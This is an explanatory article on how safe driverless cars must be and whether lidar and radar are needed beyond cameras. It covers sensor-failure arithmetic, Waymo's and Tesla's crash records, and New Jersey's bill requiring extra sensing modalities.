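The argument for accepting a car that beats the average driver is that it saves lives sooner. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), David Groves and Nidhi Kalra of RAND modelled when to allow driverless cars on the road. They found that allowing them when they were 10% safer than human drivers usually saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. The result depends on the cars improving at least as fast in wide use as before, and on the public not turning against them after early deaths.

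A sober, careful driver may be less safe after switching to a car that drives only as well as the average person, and pedestrians can't choose which car is coming. A faulty software update can also affect every car in a fleet on the same day, whereas a tired driver endangers the people around one car. Both are good reasons to want driverless cars to be safer than the average human driver by some margin.

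In Britain, 56% of respondents to an earlier government consultation supported using the careful and competent driver as the standard, and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that cars could meet this one. In workshops run by government researchers, members of the public accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's. A separate survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that raising it further could significantly increase support for self-driving cars.

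It is hard to require cars to be better than any careful person because nobody has defined that level of driving. Respondents to the British government suggested requiring a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have, or a safety record that matches some safest share of drivers. Testing a car against either standard takes crash data that early fleets lack. Industry respondents also warned that a standard above the international one would delay the cars and their benefits. They clearly have an interest in a lower standard, though that does not make safety any easier to measure.

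Much of this disagreement comes from using one standard for two questions. The first is whether a fleet should replace the drivers now on the road, which depends on how its overall record compares with theirs, including the bad drivers'. The second is whether a car drove acceptably in a given crash. That depends on the car's behaviour, and the average is no excuse, because a court would not accept it from a person. A fleet can pass one test and fail the other. Britain's Act requires both, which is the better design, although an attentive human is too low a standard wherever a machine can react in a fraction of the time.

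### Where the senses come in

None of these tests depends on which senses a driver uses. A crash rate measures how often crashes happen, and the principles in the British draft describe what a vehicle should do. The UN guidance calls its careful driver a "technology-neutral comparator". Regulation 157 sets a minimum distance at which a car must detect other road users, but it does not specify which sensors the car must use.

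The model driver in Regulation 157 reacts to the position and speed of other vehicles, which a person would see, and doesn't use hearing, touch or balance. It also brakes as if the road had a friction coefficient of 1.0. On packed snow, tyres can deliver only about a quarter of the model's 0.774 g of braking, so it would class some unavoidable crashes as preventable by a careful driver. A fair model for winter roads would need to account for how slippery the surface is, which people judge partly by feel.

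A missing sense can affect the result only through what the car does. Under the British draft, vehicles should interact safely with emergency services. A car can meet that principle by pulling over for an ambulance, whether it heard the siren or saw the lights, but excellent microphones are not enough if it blocks the ambulance. Crash records leave out delayed ambulances, so a behavioural test is better than crash records for assessing hearing.

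A vision-only fleet's driving record could therefore settle whether vision alone is enough, a question that human driving leaves open. The fleet would have to drive enough miles on comparable roads, and its operator would have to publish both the mileage and the crashes. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo's competitors publish very limited mileage figures or none.

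## Do lidar and radar make driverless cars safer?

Lidar and radar measure things that no human sense measures, so the case for them doesn't depend on how people drive. They also work almost as well in many conditions where cameras fail. How much safer they make a car depends on how often cameras miss something the other sensors would have caught, and on what the software does when the sensors give conflicting readings.

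### Measuring distance and speed directly

When software estimates distance by comparing the views of two cameras, its error grows with the square of the distance. A pair of good cameras 20 centimetres apart would be off by about 4 metres at 100 metres and about 16 metres at 200. Lidar's error hardly grows with distance, because it comes mainly from timing. A timing error of 0.2 billionths of a second changes the measured distance by 3 centimetres, whether the object is 20 metres away or 200.

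Radar measures speed from the Doppler shift, which is 2*vf*/*c* for an object approaching at speed *v*, where *f* is the radar's frequency and *c* the speed of light. Car radars work at about 77 billion cycles per second, so a car closing at 20 m/s shifts the echo by about 10,000 cycles per second. Radar needs only one measurement to do this, while a camera system has to compare images taken at different times. If the camera system estimates the distance twice, half a second apart, and each estimate has a random error of 1 metre, its speed estimate will typically be wrong by about 2.8 m/s. Using more images reduces the error but takes longer.

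Radar is limited here too, because the Doppler shift measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. A pedestrian walking straight across the road approaches the car no faster than the lamp posts do, so this speed alone doesn't distinguish the two.

Sterling Anderson, who ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in 2015 and 2016 and is now chief product officer at General Motors (GM), argued for keeping radar in an interview with The Verge on 27 October 2026. According to IT之家's *通用汽车自动驾驶保留雷达，高管称纯视觉是无视物理规律* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he said that cameras, unlike radar, cannot see through thick fog or measure instantaneous speed, so a camera-only car is bound to get into trouble in some situations. He added that radar is cheap and called the insistence on removing it a strange faith that ignores physics.

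Anderson has a commercial interest here, since GM plans to put cameras, lidar and radar on the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, for a motorway system that should keep driving even if the driver falls asleep. The system would give about ten minutes' notice before the driver had to take over, and would leave the motorway and park if the driver didn't respond. Such a system cannot hand over control when the sun gets in its cameras. In *GM Plans to Bring Eyes-Off Driving to the Escalade IQ in 2028* (Jennings, 2026), GM's Mandi Damman gives the same reason for fitting lidar and overlapping sensors.

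Anderson also said that lidar helps cameras improve, because engineers can train the two together. RJ Scaringe, who runs the electric-car maker Rivian, made a similar point in Stratechery's *An Interview with Rivian CEO RJ Scaringe*. When a camera records a distant blur, lidar and radar can show much sooner whether it is a car, and the neural network that interprets the camera images can learn from the answer. Tesla used radar this way in 2019 to train a network to estimate the distance of other cars. But a few hundred development cars could collect such data, so its value for training is not a reason to put lidar on every car.

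### When the cameras record too little

Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, gave examples of camera failures in his August 2026 talk, which Electrek described. In a dust storm in Phoenix, the cameras recorded almost nothing while lidar clearly detected a pedestrian at the roadside. His other examples were people climbing over a concrete barrier onto a road at night and children chasing dogs across an unlit street. He also showed a Waymo with a camera blocked by a tree branch that the wipers could not clear. The car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot.

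The examples show that the cameras on a real car sometimes fail when lidar doesn't. But Waymo chose them, and they don't show how often this happens. Lidar can fail too. Whiteside, the Five engineer who defended lidar in Autonomous Vehicle International, said that it works poorly in rain and fog. Miller describes dust obscuring both the cameras and the lidar in the desert races, while radar could still detect metal obstacles. A thin dust cloud may reflect only part of a lidar pulse, leaving enough light to reach a pedestrian and come back, but a dense one reflects nearly all of it.

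| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | Depend on headlamps and street lights | Little affected | Little affected |
| Low sun | Lose contrast | Slightly noisier | Little affected |
| Thick fog or dust | Poor | Shorter range | Little affected |
| Reading signs and light colours | Good | Poor | Cannot do it |
| Telling apart objects close together | Good | Good at short range | Usually poor |
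| Person hidden behind a van | Blocked | Blocked | Usually blocked |

A car with cameras, lidar and radar should seldom lose all three at once, because most of the conditions in the table affect them differently. The exception is the condition in the last row, which is common in cities.

### Misses multiply and false alarms add

Suppose that cameras miss a hazard once in 100,000 cases and that lidar misses one once in 1,000. If one kind of miss has nothing to do with the other, both sensors miss the same hazard once in

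100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million cases.

If cameras miss one hazard in 100,000 and lidar misses one in 1,000, adding lidar would cut missed hazards by a factor of a thousand, provided the two sensors' misses are independent. But misses often share a cause, such as fog or a parked van. If lidar also misses one in ten of the hazards that cameras miss, adding it cuts missed hazards only by a factor of ten. In a fleet that meets a million hazards a day, cameras alone would miss ten a day. Adding lidar would reduce that to one a day with this much overlap, or one every hundred days if the misses were independent.

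The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(cameras miss) × P(lidar misses, given that the cameras missed).

How well lidar performs on average therefore matters less than how well it performs when cameras fail. Even a very accurate lidar would not make a car safer if it failed whenever the cameras did.

If a car brakes whenever either its cameras or its lidar report a hazard, the false alarms from both add up. Suppose the cameras report a hazard that isn't there once in 20,000 miles, and lidar does so once in 10,000. The car will then brake for nothing three times in 20,000 miles. In a fleet that drives 500,000 miles a day, that is 75 times a day, and each sudden stop may cause a rear-end collision. Requiring the sensors to agree removes nearly all these false alarms, but the car then misses any hazard that either sensor misses.

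| The car brakes when | Missed hazards | Braking for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The cameras report a hazard | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 20,000 miles |
| Either sensor reports one | 1 in 100 million, if misses are independent | Once in 6,700 miles |
| Both sensors report one | About 1 in 990 | Almost never |

Under the rule in the last row, adding lidar would make the car about a hundred times more likely to miss a hazard than with cameras alone.

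Two Tesla crashes show how designers can lose the benefit of a second sensor. In May 2016 and March 2019, Teslas on Autopilot drove into the sides of lorries crossing Florida highways. Both cars had forward radar as well as cameras. Miller presents the crashes as failures of vision, since the cameras did not detect a white trailer against a bright sky. The radar may well have picked up an echo from the trailer, but Musk said after the first crash that the radar ignored anything that looked like an overhead road sign, to avoid braking unnecessarily.

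### Separate systems or one combined picture

Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving chips and software for many carmakers, uses two separate sensing subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with only lidar and radar. Each builds a complete picture of the road and should be able to support driving without the other. In 2020 Mobileye released an unedited video of a test car driving around Jerusalem using only cameras.

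Keeping the two subsystems separate makes testing easier. Suppose each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours. If the errors are independent, both go wrong in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Nobody can drive 100 million hours to check that directly, but a company can drive enough to check each subsystem's error rate. The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. Confirming it takes far more driving, because testers have to wait for both subsystems to fail at the same time.

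Waymo combines its sensors earlier. Dolgov said that they are "not backups to each other", according to Electrek. Software first processes the data from each type of sensor separately, then merges the results into one view of the road. This lets the car use evidence that would be too weak on its own. For example, a faint shape in a dark image and a few scattered lidar points might each be dismissed as noise, but together they could be enough to identify a pedestrian. The drawback is that one fault in the shared network can affect the whole system, so testers cannot estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the rates of two separate systems.

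Mobileye accepts part of Tesla's argument, since its design requires cameras that are good enough to drive with, but it doesn't accept that they are safe enough to drive without a check.

### Why Tesla removed radar

Tesla began building the Model 3 and Model Y without radar in May 2021. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Karpathy said that year that Tesla's vision network had become so good that radar was holding it back and "starting to contribute noise". This is plausible for the radar Tesla used, which had coarse vertical resolution. A bridge over the road and a stopped car beneath it both return a strong, stationary echo, so the software could not reliably distinguish them by radar.

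Some of Tesla's engineers tried to persuade Musk to keep radar, according to former employees cited in IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026). Musk said in 2021 that a high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that none existed. His argument was therefore against the poor radar available then, and it has weakened now that several companies sell high-resolution ones.

In August 2025 Musk claimed more broadly on X that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention". He asked which one wins when they disagree with the cameras. He said that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer, and that contention was why Waymo's cars could not drive on motorways. Waymo opened motorway trips to the public less than three months later.

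The question has an answer, which depends on the conditions. Suppose that at a given moment the chance of a person standing ahead is 1 in 10,000. Lidar then reports a person. It nearly always does so when someone is there, and it does so by mistake once in 100,000 times when nobody is. The odds that someone is there are now

(1 / 10,000) × 100,000 = 10 to 1.

Suppose the odds that someone is in front of the car are 10 to 1 after a lidar reading, but the cameras detect nobody. In clear daylight the cameras miss a person once in 100,000 times, so their result divides the odds by 100,000. A person is then extremely unlikely, and the car should treat the lidar reading as a false detection. In blinding sun the cameras might miss half the people in front of them, so the same result only halves the odds to 5 to 1, and the car should brake.

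A car with just cameras avoids disagreement between kinds of sensor only because it has no other kind to detect people the cameras miss. Such disagreement is a problem when the software can't estimate how reliable each sensor is at that moment. Camera-only software also needs to estimate how reliable its cameras are, and the American investigation into Full Self-Driving in poor visibility alleges that the system lacks this ability.

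Tesla did not go back to combining radar with cameras for driving. Reports that it had brought radar back began in 2023, when new Model S and Model X cars turned out to contain a high-resolution radar, but its 2025 filing still described its approach as camera-only. The Cybercab it is now adding to its Austin service has no radar facing the road.

### Cost and learned vision

Lidar used to be expensive. Boss, the Carnegie Mellon University car that won the 2007 DARPA race in a mock city, carried sensors worth more than $250,000, according to Miller. In 2019 a Waymo might have carried over $100,000 of sensors and computers, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Cheap hardware let Tesla put cameras on every car it sold, and by 2019 it had collected over a billion miles of data, compared with about 10 million for Waymo.

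The gap is now much smaller. Electrek has heard that Waymo is close to producing a complete car, sensors included, for about $60,000, which would leave Tesla a cost advantage of about $20,000. Spread over a robotaxi's working life of, say, 300,000 miles, that is less than 7 cents a mile. This is a modest expense for a taxi company, but a family buying a car would notice an extra $20,000.

Tesla's better argument is that a cheaper design can prevent more crashes because it will be driven more miles. If one design prevented 80% of the crashes human drivers would have had over a billion miles, and a cheaper one prevented 50% over three billion, the cheaper design would prevent almost twice as many crashes. The argument works only if the cheaper car is much safer than human drivers, which is the point in dispute.

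Learned vision has also improved. By 2021 Tesla had a training set of a million ten-second videos, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and it produced most of the labels automatically. Its labelling software ran back and forth through each video, using later frames to correct earlier estimates. A car that is a blur 150 metres away may be 20 metres away a few seconds later, which lets the software work out where it was earlier. The network in the car learns to make the same estimate from the early frames alone. In the same article, Tianfu Wu of North Carolina State University described MonoCon, a method for estimating the position and size of objects from single flat images, and predicted that self-driving cars based purely on computer vision would become a reality.

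This kind of learning extracts more information from the light that reaches the camera. It works less well when an object barely changes the image, because the network's output is then a guess about what is there.

### Does the safety curve flatten out?

Dolgov's claim that weak sensing stops a car's progress too soon depends partly on how hard it is to improve reliability. Engineers describe reliability in nines, so a system that works 99.9% of the time has three. In the talk, which Electrek reported, he said each further nine takes roughly ten times as much work as the one before. A company can therefore choose the technology that improves fastest at first, expect that pace to continue, and get stuck before it reaches the reliability a driverless car needs.

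A simple model shows how that could happen. In the model, better software can prevent some serious crashes, and the rest happen because the sensors did not record enough. The first kind starts at 1.6 per million miles and halves every year, while the second stays at 0.1 for a car with only cameras and at 0.01 for a car with more sensors.

| Years of improvement | Cameras only | Cameras, lidar and radar |
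|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70 | 1.61 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

At the start the two cars are almost equally safe, so early progress is weak evidence of which design is better. After four years both are about as safe as human drivers or safer, based on Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. After eight years the camera-only car has nearly stopped improving, and the other car has about a sixth as many crashes. Dolgov describes this pattern.

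These numbers are invented, and the result depends entirely on the 0.1. Dolgov gave examples of camera failures but no estimate of how many crashes they would cause. If the true figure were 0.005, a camera-only car could become far safer than human drivers before it stopped improving. Better cameras would also lower the figure over time.

A car can avoid many of these crashes by slowing down. If its cameras can make out obstacles only 50 metres ahead in wet fog, and it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s², it can stop in time from 72 km/h. That is safe on a city street, but on a motorway where others are doing 110 km/h, the slower car may be hit from behind. Similarly, Miller says that in glare a camera-only car should slow down, while one with lidar can keep its speed. A robotaxi company that cared only about its crash rate could park its camera-only cars in bad weather. Some of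 the benefit of lidar and radar may therefore be a faster and more dependable service rather than fewer crashes.

### Testing with a sensor removed

The most direct test is to remove a sensor and measure what changes. Waymo did this while training its models and found that visibility was far better with cameras, lidar and radar together than without one or more of them, according to Axios. The company gave no figures. Better visibility should make a car safer, but the finding covers only what the system detects. Failing to detect some objects, such as a parked van on the far side of the road, usually doesn't make the car less safe.

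To test fairly whether a car needs lidar, engineers have to train one network with it and another from scratch without it, giving both equal amounts of data and computing power. If they instead switch off lidar in a network that has learned to rely on it, the network will do badly even if cameras alone could have been enough.

Published comparisons mostly measure how well systems detect objects. On nuScenes, a widely used set of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore, systems that combine lidar and cameras have scored well above camera-only ones at locating objects in three dimensions. An object counts as found only if the system places it close enough to its true position, so errors in estimating distance lower the score heavily. An error of a few metres matters very little for a car 80 metres ahead but a great deal for one that has just cut in.

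Tests of driving are more informative, but they require more than replaying recorded data. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that in a replay, the surrounding traffic continues as it did originally, whatever the car does. In a closed-loop simulation, other vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves, so a small perception error can lead to a crash or prove harmless.

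Cameras alone have done well in some closed-loop tests. In 2024 CarLLaVA, a camera-only network, won the sensor track of the driving contest in CARLA, an open-source simulator, although competitors were allowed to use lidar. The result shows that better software can outweigh the advantage of an extra sensor. It is weaker evidence about how cameras handle glare and darkness, because simulated images of those conditions are cleaner than those a dirty lens records on a real road.

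Nvidia, the chip company, has tested its driver-assistance system on real roads against a rival, apparently Tesla's. An Nvidia executive said that drivers took over about as often with each system, with sometimes one ahead and sometimes the other, according to an interview article on techyes.pages.dev. Nvidia's system uses radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, and its more expensive versions add lidar. The result is evidence against any large advantage for extra sensors in everyday driving. But drivers take over for many reasons, including when the car hesitates or takes a wrong turn, and the rare cases that Dolgov describes would hardly appear in such a count.

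### Waymo's record

Waymo has published the largest record of driverless driving. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the controls, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, adjusting for where in each city its cars drive most.

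| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These counts follow from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes, and they include crashes that were someone else's fault. A count of only three serious crashes is consistent with a true average anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, so compared with 58, the real reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Fatal crashes are harder to compare. At the national rate for cars on ordinary streets, human drivers would have been in only about five over this distance, so one or two more or fewer would change the result a lot.

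To calculate its reduction in injury crashes, Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to the police and raises the human total accordingly. Without this correction, the human total would be about 696 crashes and the reduction would be 74%. The reduction also varies by city, from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, mainly because the human benchmark varies. Waymo's own rate is between 0.52 and 0.86 injury crashes per million miles in all five places.

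Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, pointed out that Waymo has driven only a few thousandths of 1% of the distance Americans drive in a year, according to an article on thevergetoday.pages.dev. That fraction doesn't matter much, because a sample's reliability depends on how many crashes it contains. Waymo's contains plenty of injury crashes, though few serious ones. Critics also object that Waymo's cars often drive empty. Waymo replied that an empty car can still injure people outside it, and that its airbags deploy with or without passengers.

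### Tesla's record

Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by July 2026. Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand* compared that figure with Waymo's 220 million miles, which was the total to the end of March. Waymo drove roughly 50 million more miles in the second quarter, bringing its total to about 700 times Tesla's July figure. At that rate, Waymo covers 380,000 miles in less than a day.

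Tesla's 380,000 miles are too few for a comparison. At Waymo's human benchmark for Austin, an average driver would have about 1.2 injury crashes over that distance. The chance of having none would be 29% for that driver and 82% for one as safe as Waymo's cars, so a record with no injury crashes would be consistent with either. By the rule of three, Tesla would need more than 900,000 miles without an injury crash to show that its cars were safer than the benchmark, and nearly 18 million miles without a serious one.

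Tesla's supervised record is longer but harder to interpret. Between the summer of 2025 and mid-January 2026, Tesla reported 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin over an estimated 800,000 paid miles, or one every 57,000 miles, according to Grzelewski (2026) in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*. Almost all of those miles had a safety monitor in the car. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one crash of any size every 229,000 miles, so its robotaxis crashed about four times as often. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) also compares them with the usual figure of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, which gives a ratio of almost nine. It notes, however, that this figure leaves out the minor collisions that Tesla has to report.

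The ratio depends heavily on the benchmark. Tesla's fleet had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. Waymo's researchers used two estimates for human crashes of every size, 8.9 and 19.8 per million, so Tesla's fleet crashed either about twice as often as human drivers or slightly less often. Chance adds more uncertainty, because a fleet with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 29 per million could easily have had 14 crashes. Tesla's count may also understate the risk, because NHTSA had already stopped requiring reports of the slightest contacts when the service began, and the monitors may have prevented some crashes. On balance, the evidence suggests that Tesla's robotaxis crashed more often than human drivers in this period, but it does not support a precise multiple.

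The public data on Tesla's Robotaxi crashes do not show whether lidar would have helped. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* lists the crashes up to November 2025, which include a collision with a cyclist, an animal hit at 27 mph and a car that reversed into something at 6 mph. Tesla has withheld the description of every crash as confidential business information, whereas Waymo and Zoox publish theirs, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). Without the descriptions, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell whether a camera failed to detect the cyclist or the software detected the cyclist and made a bad decision.

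### How much of the gap comes from sensors?

Waymo's record shows that a car with lidar and radar can be much safer than human drivers, but not how much of that safety comes from the lidar and radar. Waymo also credits many other things for its success. It says that detailed maps act as a kind of memory and are especially helpful in poor visibility, which is also when extra sensors should matter most. A separate onboard safety system checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Other software looks for bad driving in millions of miles of road data every week and in tens of billions of simulated miles.

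Waymo also chooses where its cars drive and when to suspend the service, and its remote staff can advise a car that is unsure what to do. Analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limit on the data (Quartz, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis also have a limited area and remote help, so these factors don't necessarily favour Waymo, but the two services differ in all of them at once.

The types of crash that Waymo avoids give some clues about whether lidar and radar help. Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes, 389 out of 841, comes from collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where many human drivers run a red light, fail to give way or look the wrong way. Waymo had 2 injury crashes involving only one vehicle, against an expected 72. Darkness hardly affects how often people have that kind of crash, so attention and moderate speed probably explain most of the reduction.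 Waymo had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. Lidar may well have contributed to that reduction, because so many pedestrians die in the dark, but Waymo does not break the figure down by lighting conditions.

Extra sensors also don't make up for bad software. The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg and the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian both had lidar and radar.

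Austin is the best place to compare Waymo and Tesla more fairly, since both carry passengers there. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in the city by June 2026, with 0.52 injury crashes per million miles compared with a human benchmark of 3.25. If Tesla published its mileage by time of day and the descriptions of its crashes, researchers could compare the fleets on similar streets after dark and in low sun, when the effect of different sensors should be largest.

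## Should the law require particular sensors or only safe results?

A fair comparison of Tesla and Waymo would take years of driving and mileage figures that Tesla doesn't publish, but states have to decide sooner whether to allow driverless cars on their roads. They can set a level of safety and leave the design to the company, or require particular equipment. The United States has no national rules on this. According to Electrek's *New bill would ban Tesla’s camera-only Robotaxi, not Waymo*, California demands testing permits and detailed safety reports, while Texas, Arizona and Georgia let companies certify their own cars with little oversight. A bill in New Jersey would make it the first state to require sensors other than cameras, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*.

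### New Jersey's bill

The bill (S1677 in the state Senate, A3968 in the Assembly) would set up a three-year pilot programme for cars that can drive without a human ready to take over (Levels 4 and 5). The programme doesn't cover driver assistance such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised). A separate section would require sellers of new cars with such systems to tell buyers in writing what the system can and cannot do, and would bar them from marketing it in a way that implies the car drives itself.

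The dispute is about section 4(e) of the New Jersey Legislature's *Senate Committee Substitute for Senate, No. 1677* (2026), which would require every car in the programme to have "a camera system and two distinct sensing modalities". If the camera system failed, the car would still have to be able to detect and track obstacles, so that it could avoid them while reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop.

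Before removing the human driver, a company would have to test its car for at least 50,000 miles on the state's public roads with a trained person in the driver's seat. A major incident during those miles would count against the company only if the car was at fault. The company would also need $5 million of insurance for each car. Its cars would have to stay out of school zones, construction zones and areas where many pedestrians are hit, and the state would write guidelines banning them in extreme weather.

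Press reports have made some of these conditions sound stricter than they are. Electrek wrote that companies must report every crash, but the bill requires reports only when someone is killed or taken to hospital, an airbag goes off or a pedestrian is hit. DeMattia's *New Jersey Law Would Outlaw Tesla's Camera-Based Robotaxi Tech* described the 50,000 miles as "crash-free", which would rule out even a minor scrape.

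An earlier version of the bill stalled in the previous session, partly because it required five years of testing. The new version passed the Senate transportation committee unanimously on 11 May 2026, according to New Jersey Monitor's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026). An Assembly committee approved its version 4–0 on 1 June. Two members abstained, one because he wanted more crash data, according to Trenton Journal's *New Jersey moves closer to driverless car testing*.

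Both versions then went to committees that examine spending (LegiScan, *Legislative Research*). The Assembly's committee had the bill on its agenda for 23 June (FastDemocracy, *A 3968*, 2026). In July, Gil (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk’s Stubborn Insistence on Cameras Could Get Tesla’s Robotaxis Banned* that a vote was expected later in the year. Neither chamber appears to have held a final vote by early December, but the session runs through 2027.

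### What the sensor clause covers

The clause is about what happens when the cameras fail. Human driving doesn't tell us what a car should do then, even if it shows that working eyes and a brain are enough to drive. The clause would also make sense if people drove by sight alone, so it doesn't rely on the many-senses objection.

The New Jersey Legislature's text doesn't name lidar or radar, or define a sensing modality. In practice, few sensors besides those two would qualify. Ultrasonic parking sensors reach only a few metres, too short for a car to stop from normal speeds, and microphones cannot detect a parked car. A thermal camera, which forms an image from the heat that objects give off, is a harder case. It works in the dark and in glare, but a regulator might treat it as part of the camera system. DeMattia thinks the loose wording is a strength because it leaves room for new technology.

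A law that requires two types of sensor in addition to cameras would exclude a car with only cameras and radar, although radar works in nearly all the conditions in which cameras fail. The requirement makes some sense, because lidar and radar have different weaknesses.

The bill doesn't define "failure" either. A camera facing low sun still works electrically, even if its picture is useless. If failure means only a breakdown, the clause doesn't cover the glare, fog and dust in the Full Self-Driving crashes that American regulators are investigating. A company could also fit lidar and radar, use them only for emergency stops and drive by camera the rest of the time. The clause would then do little to protect a pedestrian on an unlit road.

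The bill would probably exclude Tesla's Cybercab even if Tesla added lidar and radar, because the car has no steering wheel or pedals. The bill requires a car to let a human take control, for example with the brake, accelerator or steering wheel, and the supervised miles require a person in the driver's seat who can do so. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving car safety, favours keeping such controls, partly because emergency workers may need to move a stuck car (McDee, 2026, *New Jersey proposed autonomous law could exclude Tesla camera-only tech*).

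### The sponsor, the expert and Tesla

The New Jersey bill's main sponsor, Senator Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. Riding in a Waymo in Phoenix convinced him that the technology was promising. He told The Verge that he is not against Tesla but doesn't think there is enough evidence that "a single sensor with software can handle situations that humans can". He added that cameras might eventually be able to do so (Alvarez, 2026, *New Jersey lawmakers advance robotaxi bill that would bar Tesla's camera-only fleet*).

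Zwicker's reason for his clause is broader than the clause itself, because it concerns ordinary driving and compares the car with people. It also supports asking every company for evidence about its own cars. Waymo has hundreds of millions of driverless miles as evidence, but a start-up with lidar and no driving record would meet the sensor requirement just as easily.

Koopman supports requiring more than cameras. According to The Next Web, he told The Verge that a car needs lidar to run around the clock on most of New Jersey's public roads today, and that "camera-only technology is not up to the challenge". His claim is about driving at all hours on most public roads, but the bill would require the extra sensors even for a service that ran only on dry days in daylight.

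He also argues that a small test fleet hides problems that appear when the fleet grows. Suppose the cameras miss a dangerous object once in a million miles, and each car drives 150 miles a day. A fleet of 100 cars would have one miss about every 67 days, while a fleet of 10,000 would have three every two days. The same arithmetic applies to any rare fault, including one in a car with lidar.

According to DeMattia, Koopman also argues that human brains are more powerful than AI "because we understand". If that is right, extra sensors may make a less capable computer's task easier, but they won't give it understanding.

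Tesla urged its customers to write to legislators, and Zwicker's office received about 4,000 emails in one day. Electrek reported that many senders feared losing the driver-assistance features in their cars, which the bill would still allow.

Tesla claims in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* that the bill "specifically bans Tesla from the New Jersey market". The bill doesn't mention Tesla, which could comply by adding sensors, but Tesla is the main company that would have to change its cars. Tesla also claims, wrongly, that the bill offers no route to a commercial driverless service. A company that completes the supervised miles can apply to carry passengers without a driver, though the bill would limit robotaxis to designated highways.

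Tesla points out that 578 people died on New Jersey's roads in the previous year and blames human error for more than 94% of serious crashes. That figure comes from a survey whose author warned against reading it as a statement about causes. Either way, a pilot programme could prevent few of those deaths. A thousand robotaxis driving 50,000 miles each would cover 50 million miles a year. At the average American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers covering the same distance would cause about one death every two years. A perfect fleet would prevent that death, and a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would add another. New Jersey's example to other states probably matters more than the pilot's own effect on safety.

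In the opinion article *New Jersey’s self-driving car bill would block out the people*, Rock (2026), a college student, makes a stronger objection about private owners. The bill admits manufacturers, universities, fleet operators and equipment suppliers to the programme, but not individuals. A family whose Tesla became able to drive itself could therefore not use that ability in New Jersey, whatever sensors the car had. Zwicker described the bill as aimed at commercial fleets, but its ban on operating outside the programme is wider than that. Rock also uses the human-driver argument, writing that Tesla's cars navigate with cameras and AI "just like a human driver".

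### New York

New York is considering a similar requirement for cameras and two other kinds of sensor, according to Gil, and The Next Web calls its bill nearly identical to New Jersey's. Together the two bills could close a large, densely populated region to camera-only robotaxis such as Tesla's.

Waymo already meets such sensor requirements and stands to benefit from them. It testified in favour of New Jersey's bill, but that doesn't prove it asked for the sensor clause. Electrek traces the framework to SAVE-US, a non-profit group that wants tighter rules for driverless cars. The group's campaign director, Shua Sanchez, argued at the Assembly hearing that using cameras, radar and lidar together prevents crashes best.

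Lobbying totals also don't settle whether the law should require particular sensors or only safe results. Uber and Waymo together spent more than $15 million in New York in the first half of 2026 (Jefferson, 2026, *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying*). An Uber-backed group that campaigned for changes to insurance law reported spending $12.7 million.

### Do UN rules ban vision-only cars?

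Some Tesla critics claim that other countries already ban vision-only systems from higher levels of automation. A July 2026 commentary on Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, lists UN Regulation No. 157, New Jersey's bill and a new Chinese standard as examples.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 (conditional) automation, in which the car drives itself but can ask a human to take over. It requires the car to detect what is in its own lane and the lanes on either side, up to a forward distance that the manufacturer declares. The minimum allowed distance rises with the system's top speed. The regulation doesn't require more than one kind of sensor.

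| Top speed | Minimum forward detection range | Distance to stop at 5 m/s² after a half-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 36 m |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 91 m |
| 120 km/h | 130 m | 128 m |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 148 m |

The last column is not in the regulation, but it shows how the higher limits make sense. At 120 km/h (33.3 m/s), a car travels 16.7 metres during a half-second delay. Braking at 5 m/s² then takes 33.3² / (2 × 5) = 111 metres, for a total of 128 metres. The car only has to see far enough ahead to stop with fairly firm braking, and the calculation doesn't depend on the type of sensor.

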